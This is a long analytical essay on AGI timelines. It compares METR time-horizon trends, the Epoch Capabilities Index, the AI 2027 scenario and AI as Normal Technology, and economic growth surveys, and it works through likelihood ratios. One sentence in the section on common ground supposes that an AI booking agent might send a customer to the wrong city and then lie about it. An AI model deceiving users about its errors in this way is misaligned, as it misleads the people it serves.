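Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that its human times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor a month might take a maintainer a few days.

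The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of rapid AI timelines, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

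The investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied, and concluded that the gap was "growing larger all the time".

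The second finding matters more for timelines. If messy work were always 33 times harder but AI improved at it at the same pace, AI would be five doublings behind on it, a delay of only 18 months at the current rate. If AI improves more slowly on messy work, the delay keeps growing. Suppose the 80% horizon on real work is 16 minutes and doubles every two years. The horizon would then reach a working month in about 2045 and a thousand work-years in about 2072. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's data and still have a very long timeline.

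Whether the two trends have different slopes is still unclear. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but had improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. But their data stop in early 2025, and they scored even the messy tasks automatically. Naam's data come from real work but cover only a few months at two companies. METR hadn't tested the models he compared, so he estimated their horizons from other benchmarks. Staff also probably give harder tasks to better models, which would make progress look slower than it is.

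A better version of Naam's measurement would separate the camps quickly. Starting from 16 minutes, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 2 hours 40 minutes in a year, while one that doubles every two years reaches 23 minutes. That sevenfold difference is large enough to show up even in noisy data. Someone would have to fix the set of tasks in advance, so that better models didn't get harder ones, and pay people to judge the results.

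### Whether the line will stay straight

The trend could also change direction, for example if no one pays for AI companies to keep rapidly increasing their spending on computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) thinks customers will pay. He calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But four years of eightfold growth would multiply revenue by about 4,000. Someone with a short timeline might expect something like that because AGI would be worth that much, while someone with a long timeline would expect growth in both revenue and computing spending to slow well before then.

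The line could also bend upwards if AI speeds up AI research, as METR found it was already doing at Anthropic. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Tom Davidson shortened his timeline considerably after the same finding, but warned in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that "compute bottlenecks are still plausible", since researchers with unlimited AI help would still need computers to run experiments.

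A gentle bend is almost invisible at first. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes about 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.0 months | 2.4 years |
| the same time as the last | 7.4 months | 4.7 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.8 months | 10.3 years |

The three paths reach a one-month horizon within about 24 days of each other, but they reach a thousand work-years almost eight years apart. We can't tell from METR's past data which path AI is on. An exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line, and METR sees no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR doesn't fit S-shaped curves because tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

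Doublings may not all be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises more steeply, for tasks between a month and a thousand years long.

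### Telling four months from seven

A lasting change in the doubling time would be evidence about which way the trend line is bending, but it would take a while to detect. If two horizons start at the same length and one doubles every four months while the other doubles every seven, the first will be 1.6 times as long as the second after six months, 2.4 times after a year and 5.9 times after two years.

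The interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If two readings each had an independent error of that size, the measured growth between them would have a standard error of about 1.3 doublings. The two trends would take two years to move two standard errors apart. If the second reading then landed exactly on the faster trend, the likelihood ratio would be 7.4, and a 50% belief in four-month doubling would rise to 88%. If METR's longer tasks reduced the error on each reading to a factor of 1.5 either way, equally strong evidence would take about eight months to get.

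The real answer is probably around a year. Much of the error is shared between models, so it cancels out when comparing one with another. For example, a test with unusually easy tasks makes every model look better. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But progress comes in jumps as new models are released, and one unusually good model can look like a change in the trend.

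Ryan Greenblatt (2025) uses such a reading in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* to judge how much AI progress had sped up. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically, and concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

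Even a clear change in the doubling time might not separate the camps. Seven-month doubling would have been fast enough for many people with short timelines, since it still gets AI to month-long tasks before 2030. Someone with a long timeline who thinks spending will run out in 2029 has no reason to expect a slowdown in 2027. Four-month doubling next year would hardly count against that view, though it would count against a prediction that the slowdown was about to start.

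### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures the pace of progress too, but with a different method from METR's. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year.

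The index and the time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, but at different times and by different amounts. In Epoch AI's analysis, the index accelerated by 90% in April of that year and METR's horizon by 40% in October. When two of the best measures still differ this much on a change from two years ago, nobody should expect to confirm the next one quickly. The two measures also aren't independent evidence, because the same improvements in the same models raise both.

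Progress may have accelerated a second time, at least at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This is some evidence for an upward bend, but it comes from one company's models. If the whole frontier sped up that much, the index should show it fairly quickly. At 14 points a year, the best score rises 7 points in six months. At double that pace it would rise 14, and the 7-point difference is larger than Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single models, which are only about three to five points wide.

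The index has no human unit, so it is even harder to say what score would count as AGI. Epoch AI also tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A useful forecast would be the index score at which a model first meets that standard. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should probably expect this within the next 20 points or so, which would take less than a year and a half at the recent pace. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could easily imagine models passing 200 and still falling short.

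## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two outlooks that part late

Time horizons and index scores measure what AI can do on tests. Two outlooks from April 2025 described how AI would affect companies, jobs and governments. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Three months later, members of both groups spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and couldn't find one.

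### A straight line with a bend in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional leading AI company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. By early 2026, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China centralises its AI research in mid-2026. By the end of that year, the stock market has risen 30%, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington.

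AI 2027 mostly extends straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores through 2025 and 2026. The lines bend upwards in 2027 because AI does much of the research that improves AI. In January, a new model triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and over the year AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors warned that they were much less certain about this part. They thought the final year of the story could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

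Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into the invention of new methods, their development into products, and the diffusion of those products. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. On this view, AI could improve quickly in the laboratory for years while most workplaces changed slowly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing against the ideas that AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict "speed limits".

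The table compares the two outlooks for 2025 and 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't write a year-by-year forecast, so their column relies mainly on an article the two groups wrote together in November 2025, after most of the first year had passed.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | On sale in mid-2025 but unreliable and little used | Products lag well behind models | Match |
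| Benchmarks | Scores keep rising on trend | Scores keep rising, and most current tests soon become too easy | Match on scores, differ on what they mean |
| Jobs | By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others | Industries hand over tasks slowly, and people switch to other tasks | Partial match |
| AI research | Algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 | Some acceleration, but nothing dramatic | May differ, but only one gives a number |
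| Money | Leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 | No number | One is silent |
| China | Centralises AI research in mid-2026 | No forecast | One is silent |

When only *AI 2027* makes a forecast, we can check whether it came true, but we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. For example, we don't know whether Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought $35 billion of revenue quite likely or very unlikely.

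### What both groups signed

The search for disagreements took place in July 2025 at a workshop run by the think tank CSET. The attendees included Kapoor, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*. Carlini then drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen edited until it represented their views.

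Proponents of both outlooks defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. They broadly expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so research would speed up, but not dramatically.

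Both groups thought AI might outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the leading companies' recent technical reports. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send a customer to London by accident, whereas an AI agent might, and then lie about it. Both groups also agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically the same as when they wrote.

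Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed to the 2029 prediction "only barely", because their medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The shared prediction hides a real difference in probabilities. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor would have given AGI by 2028 a 1% chance, compared with 27% in Kokotajlo's forecast. They could all agree that AGI probably won't arrive by then, but if it did, the likelihood ratio would be 27 in favour of Kokotajlo's view. If it didn't, the ratio would be 0.74, which would lower a 50% belief in his view to 42%.

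The two groups disagreed about what benchmark scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor said that superhuman scores on SWE-bench, which tests AI on real software problems, wouldn't show that AI could start replacing software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 group agreed that scores overstate how useful AI is, but thought the gap was smaller. They treat tests of how well AI can do AI research, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate that research. They also expected AI to eventually stop making mistakes as a travel agent, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

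Narayanan and Kapoor said their view would be proven wrong if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They expect that building it would take a long process of learning from real-world use, which AI companies can't shortcut by scaling up models in the laboratory. They had written earlier that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if companies achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The AI 2027 group named no equally clear test, but if AI still can't book flights reliably in 2036, that should count against their view.

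Most of these tests come too late to help anyone choose between the outlooks now. One reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The article had said only that the two groups were working on ways to measure which future was coming.

### Sixty-five per cent of the scenario's pace

The AI Futures Project has checked its AI 2027 predictions more than once. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means progress exactly as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Weighted equally, the 15 predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first and got 58 to 66%. Their headline figure was 65%.

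The results for individual predictions varied a lot. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. The leading American company was at most about two months ahead of its American rivals, rather than the three to nine months they had imagined. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some had been easy. For example, their description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

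The group then applied the slower pace to the rest of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff to superintelligence lasts from January to December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the group expected computing power to grow more slowly later on, they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

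Progress was behind forecast on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the second half of AI 2027. A randomised trial by METR had found that early-2025 coding tools made experienced programmers slower. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. According to a reply on the project's blog, the grade is arguably too harsh because AI's contribution did grow during 2025, from a lower base than the project had assumed.

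In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace now looked more like 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%. The later range isn't fully comparable with the first, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which it had done badly. It also counted the section on China as a miss, since there was no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects. Its largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey it had chosen as a measure.

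### What an accurate beginning shows

*Checking in on AI-2027*, the first informal review of *AI 2027*, appeared within six months of the scenario and found that essentially everything it had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The post says these were the easiest predictions to check, but concludes that nobody should dismiss such scenarios after a start this good.

That conclusion is reasonable, but inferring that the rest of the story has become likely would be a much bigger step. Early events support *AI 2027* over *AI as Normal Technology* only to the extent that the normal-technology view made them less probable. Suppose *AI 2027* gave a 60% chance to events running roughly on pace through 2026, and *AI as Normal Technology* gave 50%. If events do run on pace, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a 50% belief in *AI 2027* rises to 55%. If the normal-technology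 view had given only 10%, the ratio would be 6 and the belief would rise to 86%. Unreliable assistants and rising benchmark scores are closer to the first case, since both groups expected them.

The stretched dates have the same weakness. Dividing the time to takeoff by 0.65 or 0.75 gives a later date for takeoff but still assumes that it will happen. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could follow the scenario at three-quarters speed through 2026 and then continue on the same trend without taking off.

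In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted models that reason step by step, export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Someone who gets such details right probably understands the field better than most people, and deserves more trust about 2027 too. But extending trends well is a different skill from knowing when a trend will break, and Kokotajlo's group itself said that the part of the scenario after 2026 was less well supported.

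People with long timelines can make the same mistake. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of concluding from AI's gradual early effects that it resembles past technologies, when the effects may be gradual only at first. Both outlooks included a quiet 2025, so it can't show that AI is a normal technology either.

The two camps' benchmark forecasts do differ, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which people with shorter timelines tended to expect faster gains. Respondents as a whole predicted that the best model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. They also expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. The benchmark shortfall should therefore count slightly against short timelines, while the higher revenue may count slightly in their favour. Someone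 whose timeline is long because they distrust benchmarks would learn little from the SWE-bench result.

### From 2028 to 2030 and back

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use their group's definition of AGI given earlier, have published their median forecasts for years. Both used to have long timelines, with Kokotajlo's median at roughly 2070 in 2018 and Lifland's at 2060 in 2021. The table starts with the publication of *AI 2027* and combines figures from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

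| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two versions of their forecasting model gave early dates for superhuman coding |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and METR's trial of coding tools |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
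| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments for what it left out |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; rapid adoption of coding agents |

Some of these changes had little to do with AI. Lifland's median moved two years later in mid-2025 partly because the group had found mistakes in its calculations. In April 2026, by contrast, there was plenty of news about AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one.

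The August update made only a small change, but the next update made a large one. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Within three months, the group had gone from thinking the scenario's speed-up of AI research was too fast to thinking it was too slow. Much of that swing probably came from better information about Anthropic, since AI is unlikely to have changed so abruptly.

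All the forecasters in the update now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers it would choose over the best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress. Some of them therefore have a median AGI date no later than 2028, which was Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* came out.

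### Can anyone score the slower view?

*AI 2027* can be checked against events because it is full of dates and numbers. One complaint about *AI as Normal Technology* is that it is too vague to be proven wrong. It is consistent with both high benchmark scores and clumsy assistants. Narayanan and Kapoor even agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet and may eventually automate most cognitive tasks. According to this complaint, almost anything short of strong AGI would count as normal.

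They reply that AI as Normal Technology does rule out some outcomes, above all strong AGI within the decade, and that its main predictions concern adoption and usefulness, which benchmarks don't measure. This is a fair answer to the charge that nothing could refute their view. But it doesn't help much in telling the two outlooks apart in the short run, because slow adoption in 2026 fits both.

Narayanan has also offered at least one earlier test. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is close to a good near-term test because it has a date and he said how he would respond, but he would also have had to specify how general the assistant must be and how often it may fail. By late 2026, AI agents could do long programming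 jobs, and an optimist and Narayanan might disagree about whether that met the test.

The joint article contains the best near-term forecast that the long-timeline side has put in writing, and parts of it already look wrong. It predicted that before strong AGI arrived, AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods. A year later, the best model had a time horizon of about a working week. The article also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical work in 2026 already makes that look wrong, more than two years before that date, at least if mathematics counts as science. Narayanan and Kapoor signed both predictions, but so did Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. These failures are a reason to trust both groups a little less about the near term, but they are weak evidence about which group has the better view of 2035.

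The article's prediction that AI research would accelerate only modestly before strong AGI is harder to score because it included no number. A speed-up of 1.7 times at one company might count as modest or dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the obstacles they care about are outside the laboratory, in adoption and real-world feedback. But they said that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, so they should count a partial version of it as at least some evidence against their view.

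How much the speed-up supports the faster outlook depends on the probability Narayanan and Kapoor would have given it beforehand, which nobody wrote down. Under even the most aggressive of the AI 2027 group's models, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. If Narayanan and Kapoor would have given it 1%, the likelihood ratio is at most 4, which would raise a 50% belief in the faster outlook to at most 80%. If they too would have given it nearly 4%, the ratio is at most about 1, and the finding would be no reason to prefer Kokotajlo's outlook to theirs, even though it brought his forecast for automated AI research forward by a year or more.

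## Economic forecasts: similar expectations for 2030 across expert groups

Economists and AI specialists gave nearly the same forecasts for economic growth to 2030, and people who thought rapid AI progress more likely expected only slightly more growth. Growth statistics over that period will therefore probably not help much in choosing between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. It reported the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts". Respondents divided 100% between three descriptions of what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030. The table gives each group's average.

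| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all five-day programming jobs; drive a taxi anywhere | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

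Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The rapid scenario is close to AGI with capable robots added, so its probability is a rough guide to how likely people thought AGI was by 2030.

These groups differ by occupation, not by timeline, so their similar averages don't show that people with short and long timelines agree. Economists disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving the slow scenario a 17% chance or less and another quarter giving it 60% or more. Few respondents seem to have had very short timelines, since three-quarters of the economists and three-quarters of the AI experts gave rapid progress a 20% chance or less. Fewer than 150 of the 4,866 experts invited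 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so it may have missed some people with the strongest views.

### Growth and work in each scenario

The median respondent in every group, including the economists, expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year over the five years to 2030, compared with 2.4% over the previous five. The labor-force participation rate, which is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

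| Scenario for AI in 2030 | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

Participation falls even in the slow scenario, largely because the population is ageing. Assuming rapid AI progress, AI experts expected growth of 3.7% by 2030, only 0.4 points above the economists' forecast, and 5.3% by 2050, 1.8 points above it.

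Karger and colleagues came closest to comparing timeline camps when they split the economists by the probability they gave rapid progress. Those above the median forecast slightly higher growth and slightly lower participation, but the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Economists thought rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth by 2030. One who gives it a 20% chance should therefore forecast only about 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 6.7%, if they agree about everything else. (Those were the top and bottom quartiles.)

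### How much a growth figure would reveal

The economists were also very uncertain about growth within each scenario. If AI progress is rapid, their combined forecast for growth in 2030 is roughly a bell curve centred on 3.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If it isn't, the centre is 2.4% and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. For 2050, the centres are about 3.7% and 2.3%, and the standard deviations are 2.7 and 2.0 points. These approximations give the likelihood ratios below, in favour of AI progress to 2030 having been rapid. The starting probability of rapid progress is the economists' 14%.

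| Average growth over five years | Ratio, 2030 | Belief in rapid progress | Ratio, 2050 | Belief in rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.62 | 9% | 0.67 | 10% |
| 4% | 1.3 | 18% | 1.0 | 15% |
| 5% | 3.1 | 33% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 6% | 9.6 | 61% | 2.8 | 31% |

Growth of 4% would hardly change anyone's mind. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also gave this threshold a low value. Growth of 5% would be more informative, but on these curves it has only about a 5% chance by 2030.

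Waiting until 2050 doesn't help distinguish the scenarios. The gap between the centres of the growth forecasts widens from 1.0 to 1.4 points, but the uncertainty around them grows almost as fast, so any given growth figure separates the scenarios less well than in 2030. Participation is only a little better. The slow and rapid forecasts are 2.2 points apart in 2030 and 4.2 in 2050, but the standard deviation of all the economists' forecasts rises from 4.0 to 6.7 points. This is partly because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and a country with slow progress until then could easily have caught up by 2050.

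### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they expect AI to progress at different rates, or because they expect the same progress to have different economic effects. Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement over AI's economic impact was mainly about how fast AI would improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by working out how much of the variation in forecasts came from each of these differences.

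Their method amounts to repeatedly picking a scenario, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's forecast. The growth rates vary for four reasons:

| Source of variation in growth | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
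| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The second and fourth rows show the disagreement between economists. For 2030 they add up to 16.4% of the total variation, and 98% of that disagreement is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. Most of the total variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty, because the typical economist thought a wide range of growth rates plausible.

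Cunningham could reply that respondents understood "rapid" differently, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics was really about AI. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so any disagreement about which of those two was likelier counts as disagreement about economics. That can't explain much, because the two growth forecasts are only 0.6 points apart.

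The choice of respondents probably matters more. The fourth row is small partly because hardly any economist thought rapid progress likely. If half of them had given rapid progress a 60% chance and the other half 5%, as people from the two timeline camps might, the share of disagreement about AI would have risen from 2% to about 17%. That share would be higher still if they expected rapid AI progress to add much more than one percentage point to growth, as some people with short timelines do. So the result describes economists well but may not apply to the argument over AGI timelines.

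Two people could see the same weak growth figures and draw different conclusions about AI. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2029 and slow adoption afterwards would have no reason to lengthen their timeline if growth in 2030 were 2.5%.

### The expert panel and its disputed 23%

Questions about economic growth may be unusually poor at separating forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts who answer monthly surveys about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The panel started in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its early questions included ones on electricity use, new drugs, driverless taxis and the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

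On questions that allowed a range, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For example, a quarter of the experts thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter thought they would bring in less than 10%.

Disagreement made up only 16% in the economists' growth forecasts, compared with 51% in the panel's. Suppose two forecasters are an average distance apart, with equally wide bell curves, and the result lands exactly where one of them expected. The likelihood ratio in that person's favour is about 1.9 with the panel's share of disagreement and about 1.1 with the economists'. Questions about AI itself, or about particular uses of it, therefore look more promising than questions about growth, although many of the panel's answers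 are for 2030 or 2040.

The survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each of the same three scenarios in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. This was one of the panel's most quoted results. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

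The share of the panel an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks 80% of the panel would choose that scenario if it happened and 15% would choose it even if it didn't. The expected share is then 21.5%, more than twice the expert's probability. Nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written and how many simply gave their own probability. The institute corrected the wording in December 2025, so the 23% is now a forecast of how panelists will vote.

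Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which might have pushed answers upwards. Murphy replied that respondents could choose that scenario as the best match for even slower progress, and that some thought AI had already reached it. Both criticisms partly apply to the 2026 study, which used similar scenarios and asked respondents to predict an expert panel's judgement. Its 14% figure for rapid progress is probably a less precise guide to AGI timelines than the decimal places in the original suggest. The panel's 49–51 split is more reliable because it comes from questions that people answered with ranges.

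In February 2026, the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the median in the original study, but still forecast growth of 2.5% to 2030. The two samples contained different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But we would expect this result if even a large difference in views about AI hardly affects growth forecasts.

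### Late 2026: 4.3% growth and two ways to read it

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The third-quarter rate is higher than the economists' median forecast even for rapid AI progress, and someone with a short timeline might take it as early evidence for their view.

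Someone with a long timeline can answer that quarterly growth is very noisy. It has ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, so the revision alone was nearly as large as the one-point gap between the scenarios. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an estimate that growth is already slowing to 2.9%.

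Quarterly growth is noisy, so this evidence is weak. If growth typically varies by 2 points around its trend, a 4.3% quarter is about 1.4 times as likely under a 3.4% trend as under a 2.4% trend. The second quarter's 2.2% is 0.84 times as likely. Together they raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 16%, and even that assumes that rapid AI progress would already have lifted growth by 2026.

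Productivity, or output per hour worked, should reflect AI's effects more directly. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it rose by only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The economists had forecast average productivity growth to 2030 of 2.0% under slow AI progress, 2.5% under moderate and 3.2% under rapid. The quarterly figure is above their rapid forecast, but the yearly figure is close to their slow one. The yearly figure is the better guide because it averages out some of the noise, though one year is still a short time to judge a five-year trend.

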